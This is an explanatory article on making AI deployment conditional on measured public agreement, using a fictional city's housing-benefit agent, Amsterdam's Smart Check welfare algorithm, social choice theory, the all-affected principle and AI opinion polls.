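# Making AI deployment conditional on the agreement of the people it affects

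## What an agreement condition is

An agreement condition is a rule that allows an organisation to deploy an AI system, or let it act more independently, only while a stated measure of agreement among the people the system affects stays above a stated level. As in a referendum, the public's permission decides the matter, but under an agreement condition that permission can lapse. If agreement later falls too low, the system has to stop or do less.

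In a hypothetical city, caseworkers decide claims for housing benefit, which helps low-income households pay their rent. The city wants to give this work to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. The agent would read the application, look up income and tenancy records, write to the claimant for missing papers, and then grant or refuse the claim. The city council will allow this only while residents agree.

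The city is fictional, but its plan is close to what real agencies intend. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, already makes some decisions without human input. For example, it may cancel or correct a housing allowance automatically once the recipient has obtained a pension. These decisions only apply fixed rules to undisputed facts and never use machine learning. But Kela (2026) aims to use AI as much as possible in benefit decisions by 2035.

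### The seven parts

To write its rule down, the council has to settle seven things.

| Part | The city's rule | Another choice it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Affected population (whose agreement counts) | All adults who live in the city | Only people who claim the benefit |
| Question | "Is it acceptable to you that an AI agent decides housing-benefit claims?" | "Would you prefer an AI agent or a caseworker?" |
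| Measure | Approval share: the fraction who answer yes, in a random sample of 1,000 | The average score on a ten-point scale |
| Threshold | 60% | 50%, or 90% |
| Frequency | Every six months | Once, before the launch |
| Who declares the result | The city auditor | The department that runs the agent |
| Fallback state (what happens if the measure falls short) | Caseworkers decide all claims | The agent drafts decisions and a caseworker signs them |

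Changing one entry can reverse the outcome even if no resident changes their mind. Suppose the city has 200,000 adults, of whom 20,000 claim the benefit, and that 30% of the claimants and 65% of everyone else accept the agent. The approval share across all adults is 61.5%, so the agent keeps working. If the affected population is defined as only the claimants, the share is 30% and the agent would never have started.

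The wording of the question has a similar effect. A resident who would prefer a caseworker may still find the agent acceptable, so the two questions in the table measure different things. A city that switched between them could not compare one half-year with the next. The choice of measure also determines how much the strength of residents' opinions counts. With an average rating on a ten-point scale, enthusiasm in one part of the city can offset strong objection in another, whereas an approval share counts each person equally, however strongly they feel.

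Measuring residents' agreement repeatedly lets them withdraw their permission. A reading below the threshold is the trigger that withdraws it. The city must therefore keep enough trained caseworkers available for as long as the agent might have to stop.

Someone also has to judge whether the condition has been met. A random sample of 1,000 can easily miss the true figure by three percentage points, so if 59% of the sample agree, actual support could be above or below 60%. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with technical thresholds in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, where even after testing, it may be unclear whether a system has met the threshold, and people may have to make a further collective decision about that. If the department that wants to keep the agent makes the judgment alone, the 60% threshold protects residents less than it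 appears to.

The rule covers one task at one level of autonomy, which is how much the agent may do without a person's approval. Bachmann and colleagues argue that each use needs its own authorisation because organisations often repurpose AI systems. If residents accept an agent that decides housing claims, that does not mean they accept one that searches the same files for fraud.

### Consultation and safety tests

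In a consultation, an authority asks people for their views but remains free to disregard them. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, an algorithm meant to identify social assistance applications that needed investigation. In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council concluded in March 2022 that the project should stop. It considered the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory, and thought the small share of irregular applications did not justify processing so much personal data. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control. The developers removed variables that might discriminate and continued the project.

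A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that early tests of the model showed bias against migrants and men (*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, Pulitzer Center, 2025). The team adjusted the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, and in 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and felt that councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

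The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023 because, after a test, the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city and the journalists both give this reason, but they disagree about how well the model worked. The city reports that it appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the journalists found that it flagged more people and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to flag.

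Smart Check operated under a safety condition, meaning that it could run if it passed certain tests, whatever people thought of it. A capability condition works the same way, with tests of what the system can do. In the spring of 2023, the model had passed its bias test, but the Participation Council still did not support it. If the council's agreement had been a condition, the pilot would not have begun. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have backed the idea, because "there was too much emotion in that group". If he is right, an agreement condition would have blocked the model whether or not it was fair. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, answers that possible discrimination was one of the reasons for its objection, and the pilot's results supported that concern.

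Governments can make safety conditions binding. In a 2025 memorandum, OMB, the White House budget office, instructed US federal agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that does not follow a set of minimum practices. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, which would include an agent deciding on housing benefit. According to the National Law Review, the practices include testing before deployment, impact assessments, human oversight, and remedies or appeals. An agency could follow all of them even if most claimants objected to the system. The memorandum exempts small, short pilots on certain terms, including that people can opt in and out where possible. This individual consent also differs from an agreement condition, because a claimant who opts out changes only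 their own case.

The two kinds of condition can work together, and the simplest way is to require both. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, as given by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, does this. It would prohibit the development of AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

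Bachmann and colleagues describe a tighter combination, in which people agree in advance on the test results that a system must achieve. Their example is a filter for job applications that stakeholders accept only if it shows sufficiently low bias. In the housing case, residents might accept the agent provided that it refuses no more than a certain share of valid claims. To set that share, the city could ask each resident for the highest error rate they would tolerate and take the median, the middle answer. A resident who answers "zero" would then lower the result no more than one who answers just below the median. Once the limit is set, testers decide whether the agent meets it, and residents who later change their minds cannot act on that unless the city asks again.

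### From attitudes to a decision

The city's 60% rule is one of many ways to turn residents' attitudes into a decision. Social choice theory, the study of how groups decide based on what their members want or judge, provides terms for comparing them. An approval is a person's yes-or-no attitude about whether an option is acceptable. A ranking puts several options in order of preference. A profile lists every person's attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a collective decision to each profile.

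Imagine that 100 residents consider three arrangements. Under "caseworkers", caseworkers decide every claim. Under "shared", the agent grants the clear claims and caseworkers decide the rest. Under "agent", the agent decides every claim.

| Number of residents | Ranking, best first | Arrangements they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Agent, shared, caseworkers | Agent, shared |
| 35 | Caseworkers, shared, agent | Caseworkers |
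| 25 | Shared, caseworkers, agent | Shared, caseworkers |

If the city adopts the arrangement that the most residents rank first, the agent decides everything, because 40 residents rank that arrangement first. The 60% rule forbids it, because only 40% approve of "agent". The rule allows "shared", with 65% approval, and "caseworkers", with 60%. The profile is the same in both cases, so only the aggregation rule explains the different results.

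The table records both approvals and rankings because neither can replace the other. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which person *i* attaches a value *u<sub>i</sub>*(*c*) to each option *c* and accepts *c* exactly when *u<sub>i</sub>*(*c*) ≥ *τ<sub>i</sub>*, where *τ<sub>i</sub>* is that person's cut-off. The accepted options therefore form the top of a person's ranking, but the ranking does not show where acceptance stops. Another resident could rank the options as the 35 do and still accept the shared arrangement.

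Rankings can also produce majority preferences that run in a circle, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. If a third of a group prefers *x* to *y* to *z*, another third *y* to *z* to *x*, and the last third *z* to *x* to *y*, then two-thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two-thirds prefer *z* to *x*. Approval shares avoid this problem because each option has its own share, and the shares can be ordered from highest to lowest.

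Collective consent is the permission a group gives to an option, derived by a fixed rule from what each member accepts. Dong and colleagues allow every option to receive it, or none, whereas an election must have one winner. With a threshold of 40%, all three of the city's arrangements pass. At 70%, none passes, including the one already in force. Dong and colleagues leave the threshold to be chosen for each application, and mention that 90% and 40% might suit different settings.

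If no option reaches the threshold, the city must still pay people's rent, so the rule needs a fallback that takes effect without reaching the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such rules as asymmetrical supermajority rules, in which one alternative needs a large majority and the other is the default. They violate neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat the alternatives equally. That may be justifiable where there is good reason to presume in favor of the default, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

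An agreement condition sets a presumption against the AI system, and people dispute whether that presumption is justified. Amsterdam returned to its caseworkers although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described the choice to the Pulitzer Center's reporters as "a bit like no decision". Henk Kroon, who assists benefit recipients, feared that officials could use an algorithm to "hide themselves behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct. The case for holding an AI system to a standard that the caseworkers never had to meet is much stronger if its mistakes are harder to find and correct than theirs.

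### People who never chose the agent

Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but someone who files a claim cannot choose who decides it. AI agents put more people in this position because their actions affect people other than the user. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) examines an agent that users connect to their own accounts and tools. When one employee links it to a shared workspace, email account or team calendar, it can combine colleagues' messages and schedules without their knowledge. The paper uses the term "asymmetric consent" for cases like this, where one person enables a system that affects many others.

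Few of those others have a formal say. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) finds that methods for obtaining consent from people who take part in an AI project start to fail for people outside the project whom the system affects. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30. Only one clearly showed a way for a person to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and it was a general proposal for contestable AI rather than a description of a working agent. Research papers seldom have reason to set out a complaints procedure, and a single person did the main coding, so the count is better evidence that developers and researchers publish little about such routes than that few exist.

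Public benefits do better than this in one respect, because Kela's automated decisions come with instructions for an appeal, and the fictional city would presumably offer the same. But an appeal only lets a claimant contest one refusal after it has happened. It gives neither the claimant nor the landlord waiting for the rent any say in whether an agent should decide claims at all. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whose consent should govern when an agent affects people who never dealt with it.

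## Whose agreement counts, and what it can justify

The city's 60% rule presupposes that a public body needs residents' permission before an AI agent may decide their claims. The argument for that runs as follows:

1. People whom a decision exposes to serious risk have a claim to authorise it.
2. A group's agreement can stand in for the agreement of each member.
3. A measurement can track the group's agreement.
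4. So an organisation that deploys an AI system without measured agreement acts without legitimacy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive and a normative sense of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it, and in the normative sense if it has the right to act as it does. A survey can measure only acceptance, but the conclusion drawn from it is about the right to act.

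### Being affected and having a say

The claim to authorise a risk usually rests on the all-affected-interests principle, the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to AI because AI systems influence who gets a loan or a university place. But it argues for public input, which is less than a power to permit or forbid.

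*Who Should Decide?* (2024) objects that people often have a great deal at stake in a decision but no right to take part in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of marriage, where rejected suitors get no vote. Job candidates, similarly, don't sit on the committee that chooses among them. The chapter argues that the people affected can usually expect whoever decides to consider their interests. On this view, the council would owe claimants close attention to the agent's error rate but would not have to give them a veto.

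Defenders of the principle reply that it operates only within existing rights, such as the right to choose whom to marry. A better reply for the housing case is that the claimant is in someone else's power. A rejected suitor can look elsewhere, but only one office can grant the housing benefit. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, use a similar test when they ask who should set an AI system's values. An assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its user if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, but it might if everyone had to shop through it. By that standard, the people affected have a strong claim to authorise a benefits agent and a weak claim to authorise one chatbot among many.

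### Who is affected?

Suppose the council can pay for the agent either by dismissing forty caseworkers or by closing a swimming pool. The first choice harms the caseworkers and the second harms the swimmers. If only the people whom the decision actually harms may vote, nobody can tell who is eligible until the vote is over.

This is the boundary problem as the political theorist Robert Goodin formulated it in 2007. Lagerspetz (2015) reports in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the possible choices could affect. But the council could spend the same money on almost anything, so the list of possible choices has no natural end. Goodin accepts the consequence that ideally nearly every person alive would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. He concedes that this may be impractical and suggests looking for the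 nearest feasible arrangement. Lagerspetz answers that any feasible arrangement needs a boundary, and that the principle, read this way, no longer helps to draw one.

A vote can't settle whose agreement counts, because someone must first decide who votes. Bachmann and colleagues propose deciding the relative weight of different groups democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, but someone has to choose that council too. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. A procedure meant to provide justification has its own rules, which some people may reasonably reject.

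No procedure seems to avoid this problem completely. In practice, a city has to start from some boundary and be ready to move it. This fits a modest use of the principle that Fung and Gray describe as a "democratic tripwire". If a decision harms people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to include them.

**Non-users.** The landlord waiting for the rent is easy to include. It is harder to decide whether to include the 180,000 adults in the city who do not claim the benefit, most of whom have little at stake. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people with a real interest in a decision and a million without one, all with equal votes, so that the thousand no longer govern themselves. Goodin thinks including people with no stake is harmless because they would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that they often vote from prejudice or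 from a wish to control how others live.

Goodin's defence also fails arithmetically when applied to an agreement condition. Suppose 200,000 people are asked, 90% of the 20,000 claimants among them accept the agent, and everyone who isn't a claimant answers at random. The approval share is then about 54%, so the agent fails a 60% threshold. Random answers cancel out only when the threshold is 50%. With a higher threshold, they make the fallback more likely.

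The all-affected principle might give a say to someone abroad who owns a flat in the city. A rival principle, which gives a say to everyone subject to a government's authority, would exclude them. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose version of the all-affected principle shaped the modern debate, took seriously a Latin American friend's half-joke that his people should vote in US elections. Identifying the affected people is even harder for a general-purpose model. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that the public for such a model keeps shifting and growing as people find new uses for it. Even if a company measures agreement among the right people at launch, it could therefore be measuring the wrong group a year later.

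**Children.** Lagerspetz limits the principle to competent adults, expressly to set aside the controversy over children. But when a wrongly refused claim puts a home at risk, the children living there are affected too. The city could count them indirectly by giving a parent's answer more weight for each child, though the parent would still decide what to answer.

**Future people.** Lagerspetz accepts that having someone speak for people not yet born may improve a decision, but he denies that this is participation, because the unborn cannot authorise their representative. Measuring agreement repeatedly helps a little, because a child who is twelve now can answer the city's question in six years, but only if the city can still go back to caseworkers by then.

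### Weighting by stake

One response to over-inclusion is to include everyone but weight their votes by how much they have at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend this with an example in which three people face three decisions. Each decision matters immensely to a different person, who votes yes, and hardly at all to the other two, who vote no. With equal votes, all three proposals fail, and everybody loses the decision they cared about most. If votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass.

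Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, writes the rule as a formula. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be person *i*'s stake in the decision, let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if that person consents and 0 if not, and let *θ* be the threshold. The group authorises the decision exactly when

*s*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s<sub>n</sub>c<sub>n</sub>* ≥ *θ* (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s<sub>n</sub>*).

In the city, 30% of the 20,000 claimants and 65% of the other 180,000 adults accept the agent. If each non-claimant has a stake of 1 and each claimant has a stake of *w*, the consenting share is (6,000*w* + 117,000) / (20,000*w* + 180,000).

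| Claimant's stake (*w*) | Weighted share that consents | Result at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | Agent may run |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | Agent may just run |
| 2 | 58.6% | Agent may not run |
| 5 | 52.5% | Agent may not run |
| 10 | 46.6% | Agent may not run |

The agent loses its permission if a claimant's stake counts for more than 1.5 times a neighbour's. Someone whose rent depends on the outcome very likely has at least that much at stake, but it is hard to say whether the right number is 2 or 10. Farzulla recommends repeating the calculation for every plausible set of stakes and, if the verdict changes, reporting that it depends on unresolved measurement choices. The city would have to report this if *w* could be anywhere from 1 to 5, because the verdict changes within that range.

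Stake weighting could favour the rich. A landlord with two hundred tenants on housing benefit has more money depending on the agent than any claimant does. Angell and Huseby reply that the sum at stake does not determine how strong an interest is, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. Goodin and Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among the decisions that affect them. Farzulla warns that people may exaggerate their stakes, and concludes that the weights should come from exposure that someone can audit.

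### Why a majority cannot consent for a minority

Consent in the ordinary sense is an act. A claimant who knows how the agent works, could have a caseworker instead without being worse off, and ticks a box to allow the agent has given **actual consent**. A claimant who just keeps filing claims after the switch to the agent has acquiesced, perhaps because they need the money for rent. Farzulla does not treat silence or a failure to leave as authorisation by default.

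**Hypothetical consent** is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Under the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle, for example, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. Lagerspetz points out that nobody actually has to give their assent. **Approval** need not involve consent, since people approve of many things they have never been in a position to permit.

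If 61.5% of 200,000 adults accept the agent, 123,000 accept it and 77,000 do not. The 123,000 can consent only for themselves, so the group's agreement does not amount to the consent of each member. Treating it as individual consent needs a separate defence.

John Locke argued that people who join a political community agree to let its majority bind them. Few residents of any city have explicitly agreed to this, and because moving away is expensive, staying doesn't clearly show agreement. Farzulla argues that even a resident who did authorise a procedure authorised it only within its stated scope and duration. Voting in a council election years before anyone proposed an AI agent would hardly count as authorising the agent.

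Under Farzulla's own, stricter axiom, nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise. This requires unanimity (*θ* = 1), and Farzulla calls every lower threshold a relaxation of the axiom. Stakes then only determine who is in the group, since anyone with a stake above zero has a veto. Such a rule would forbid almost everything, including the caseworkers. If each of the city's 200,000 adults had a 99.99% chance of accepting the agent, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about two in a billion.

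A weaker form of the premise is easier to defend. People who disagree about a shared arrangement still have to settle on one, and counting their answers treats them as equals. This may justify overruling the 77,000, but it doesn't justify saying that they agreed. Some rules add protection by letting a large enough minority block an option. Cohen and Suzor argue for another safeguard, a standing power to contest decisions, like that provided by courts and ombudsmen in government. They note that a majority may not recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group, and that a deliberation that ends in consensus can hide who was excluded from it.

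### Can a survey record permission?

In the city's survey, 1,000 people say whether they find the agent acceptable, and nobody asks the other 199,000. Even those who answer may not know that their answers decide anything. On a strict view of consent, the survey estimates how many people would give permission if asked, which is closer to hypothetical than actual consent.

In partial reply, *Legitimacy as Affirmation* argues that attitudes of acceptance carry more moral weight than most theorists have thought, because citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to use its power over them. If so, measured approval can carry some moral weight even though it is not consent. But only those who affirm the state grant this licence, so it does not cover the minority either.

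The city also has to decide how to count people who don't reply. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people sampled reply, and 500 of them accept the agent. The acceptance rate is 62.5% of those who replied, 50% of the sample if non-replies count as refusals, and 70% if they count as acceptances. Farzulla advises reporting the range, especially where people may have stayed silent because of pressure or lack of access.

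What a "yes" can justify also depends on the alternatives on offer. If the council has let the caseworkers' backlog grow to six months, residents may accept the agent as the lesser evil without accepting the cuts that caused the backlog. The survey would record their answer accurately but overstate what they authorised. The city can reduce these problems by holding a binding ballot that states its consequences and includes a properly funded human service among the options. That costs more than a survey and is probably worth the expense only where the stakes are high.

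### Is agreement the only source of legitimacy?

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that only agreement could make the deployment legitimate. Many philosophers deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority contrasts consent theory with an instrumentalist theory, which judges an authority by how well it gets people to fulfil duties they already had. Similarly, one could argue that an agent that pays valid claims faster and more accurately than caseworkers needs no further permission.

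Steingrüber and Baum explain why that may not be enough. Reasonable people disagree about values. Residents could disagree, for example, about whether wrongly refusing one family is worse than wrongly paying three. Nobody can therefore prove that a system embodies the right values, but a political justification might make up for the lack of proof. Steingrüber and Baum do not conclude that democratic procedures are the only option. Experts could use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, and regulators could make sure that people always have several differently designed systems to choose from.

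The conclusion is therefore narrower than the original argument's. Deploying a system without agreement is hardest to justify when people cannot avoid it, when a mistake could seriously harm them, and when they disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### Agreement as evidence

So far agreement has served as authorisation, which matters even when the people giving it are wrong about the facts. It can also serve as evidence that a choice is right. Steingrüber and Baum similarly distinguish non-instrumental from instrumental reasons for letting people decide.

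Amsterdam's Participation Council gave two kinds of reasons for opposing the city's welfare algorithm. Its warning about discrimination was evidence about the algorithm, which tests could confirm or refute. It also complained about the lack of democratic control, an objection about authorisation that test results could not have answered.

The best-known argument for agreement as evidence is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When members are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. When members are right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of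 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Independence means that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. If all 101 members copy their answer from a newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum say that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions, although weaker versions exist. They add that experts can also invoke the theorem by voting among themselves.

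The theorem also needs a question with a correct answer, such as whether the agent refuses fewer valid claims than caseworkers do. The city instead asks, "Is it acceptable to you?" Each resident answers by reporting their own attitude, so there is no single answer for a crowd to converge on. The city's approval share is therefore poor evidence that the agent works well, even if it measures acceptance well.

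Discussion can make people better informed while making their judgments less independent. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, studied this with three different language models, which answered ten-option multiple-choice questions in eight professional fields over four rounds. Each model gave a probability for every option. From the second round on, each also saw a summary of all the models' reasoning and confidence from the previous round.

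The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. On 469 of these (23.9%), they ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer. The rate was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics. Including the questions on which they had agreed wrongly from the start, they ended with a wrong consensus on 586 of the 4,158 questions (14.1%) and a correct one on 3,434. Unanimity was still evidence of correctness, since about 85% of the unanimous answers were right, but almost a third of those in law were wrong.

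Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong agreements to social reinforcement. Some of those questions would have been answered wrongly even without debate, so the 23.9% does not show that debate did more harm than good. Debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate than a vote without debate.

They propose that the system decide when to act by using a shortlist of likely answers instead of agreement among the models. They average the models' probabilities and use questions with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the options above it include the correct one about 95% of the time. The system acts alone only if the shortlist has a single option, and otherwise passes it to a person. In the final round, this flagged 81.9% of the cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer and 31.9% of those where they agreed on the correct one. Simpler confidence cut-offs did nearly as well, flagging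 about 80% of the wrong agreements.

Among people too, agreement reached through discussion is probably weaker evidence than the same agreement among those who judged separately, because people also influence one another. The percentages do not carry over, because three models exchanging summaries for four rounds are very different from a town meeting, where people know things about their own lives that nobody else does and have their own reasons to keep disagreeing. The remedy carries over even less well, because it depends on an answer key. A city could build one for past benefit claims that reviewers have checked, but not for whether an agent should decide claims at all.

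The experiment also doesn't bear on authorisation, because the models had nothing of their own to give permission for. Residents who talk one another into a mistaken view of the agent's accuracy may still have authorised the agent, if they had honest information and were free to refuse. For evidence about its accuracy, the council would do better to record each resident's judgment before and after the discussion.

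## Surveys, citizens' assemblies and votes as instruments

The city auditor could use several methods to find out what residents accept. A poll of 1,000 people takes a few weeks. The council could also have a smaller group study the plan before answering, open a website to anyone with an opinion, or hold a referendum of all 200,000 adults.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What they know when they answer | Time | Could its result be a trigger? |
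|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A random sample, often 1,000 to 3,500 people | What they knew already, plus anything in the question | Days or weeks | Yes, if the wording stays the same |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, usually a few hundred | Briefing papers, group discussion, experts' answers | Months | At most for an occasional review |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 200 people, selected to resemble the population | Much the same, often in more depth | Months | Better at setting a trigger than at being one |
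| Online platform | Anyone who chooses to join | Mostly what other participants write | Weeks | No, because the participants select themselves |
| Referendum | Every voter who turns out | What the campaigns tell them | Months | It can give permission but is slow to withdraw it |

### Polls on superintelligence and the pace of AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, published a poll to support it. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults for the poll between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after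 someone had confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe.

The statement also calls for "strong public buy-in", which neither answer mentions. The 64% therefore includes anyone who would let a company build superintelligence once scientists were satisfied, without asking the public. The poll is good evidence that Americans are cautious, but it provides very little evidence about whether they want to make superintelligence conditional on public agreement.

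The 5% is presumably only part of the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as "bought in", meaning that they wanted development either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Cautious respondents outnumber the whole bought-in group by four to one, compared with about thirteen to one for the two published figures.

AP-NORC, a survey centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Asked about the pace of AI development, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a Pew Research Center survey of 17–23 February, which also offered "not sure", 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not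 sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*).

The two polls look almost identical, but they could lead to opposite decisions if used as a condition. Suppose a rule lets companies continue at their present pace while at least 30% of the public thinks that pace is right or too slow. Companies could continue under AP-NORC's figure of 35% but not under Pew's 21%. Opinion could have changed in the seven months between the polls, but the extra answer is enough to explain the gap.

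Offering a milder option makes an even larger difference. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), respondents chose among four things that US companies could do. Only 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted them to slow down. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to agree or disagree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, and 82% agreed. The two questions describe different systems and different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone content with a slowdown could choose one in the first poll but could only agree or disagree with a halt in the second.

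Mentioning a trade-off doesn't always reduce support. A Quinnipiac University poll found 86% in favour of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. A personal financial cost seems to matter more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. A city that asks residents about its benefits agent should therefore tell them what keeping the caseworkers would cost them, as well as what the agent might get wrong.

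### Can a poll be a trigger?

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys from March to October 2026, each with a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the share of positive answers depended heavily on the question. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, and let them answer "equally". Only 9% were more excited, while 52% were more concerned and 37% answered "equally". When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

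The direction of opinion is therefore well established, at least in the United States. But an agreement condition requires comparing one number with a threshold, and the positive share here is either 9% or 34%.

Asking the same question each time helps a great deal. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited as 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, and then 52%, 51%, 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026. A monitor would want a series like this, with one large jump that is hard to mistake for noise and little movement afterwards. But a rule that withdrew permission whenever the share rose above 50% would have withdrawn it in 2023, restored it in 2025 and withdrawn it again in 2026. The last two changes would have rested on movements of one or two points, well within sampling error. The AI Policy Institute reports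 a margin of 4.2 points either way for 1,007 respondents, so the margin for the city's sample of 1,000 could easily be wider than the three points expected from simple theory.

The margin of error also assumes that the pollster picked the respondents at random. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

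Even a well-chosen sample may know little about the subject. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that her team avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias", and that on some AI questions up to about a fifth of respondents say they are not sure. People who know more about AI also answer differently. When Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, 79% of those with high scores considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI, at 52%. These results make it hard to guess which way public opinion would move if people learned more.

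### Asking people after they have learned more

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample, give its members briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several on AI with Meta. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the one from October 2024, in which about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals about AI agents. A control group of another 1,000 or so answered both surveys without deliberating, since news about AI could have changed everyone's opinion between the surveys.

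In several countries, participants came away with a much more positive view of AI's benefits. Support fell for the claims that proactive agents are intrusive and that people will feel less lonely with AI, and rose for the claims that agents save companies time and help people become more creative. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants still wanted control, preferring to choose actively whether an agent remembers their behaviour. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own unless the agents made clear what they were doing.

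These changes make an agreement condition harder to apply. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and 55% of the city's residents accept the benefits agent in an ordinary poll, but 68% do after a weekend of discussion. The higher figure is a better guide to what residents would accept if they were well informed, but nearly all of them are not, and their actual acceptance is below the threshold. If the council acts on the higher figure, it relies on hypothetical consent. It should probably treat the difference as a reason to explain the plan better, and base the decision on a measurement of the whole population.

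A citizens' assembly goes further than a deliberative poll because its members write recommendations together. Taiwan held one in 2024 on scam advertisements that used AI-generated deepfakes. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do. It then chose a statistically representative group of 447 people and seated them at tables of ten. AI only facilitated the discussion. An idea went forward only if its supporter convinced the nine others at the table.

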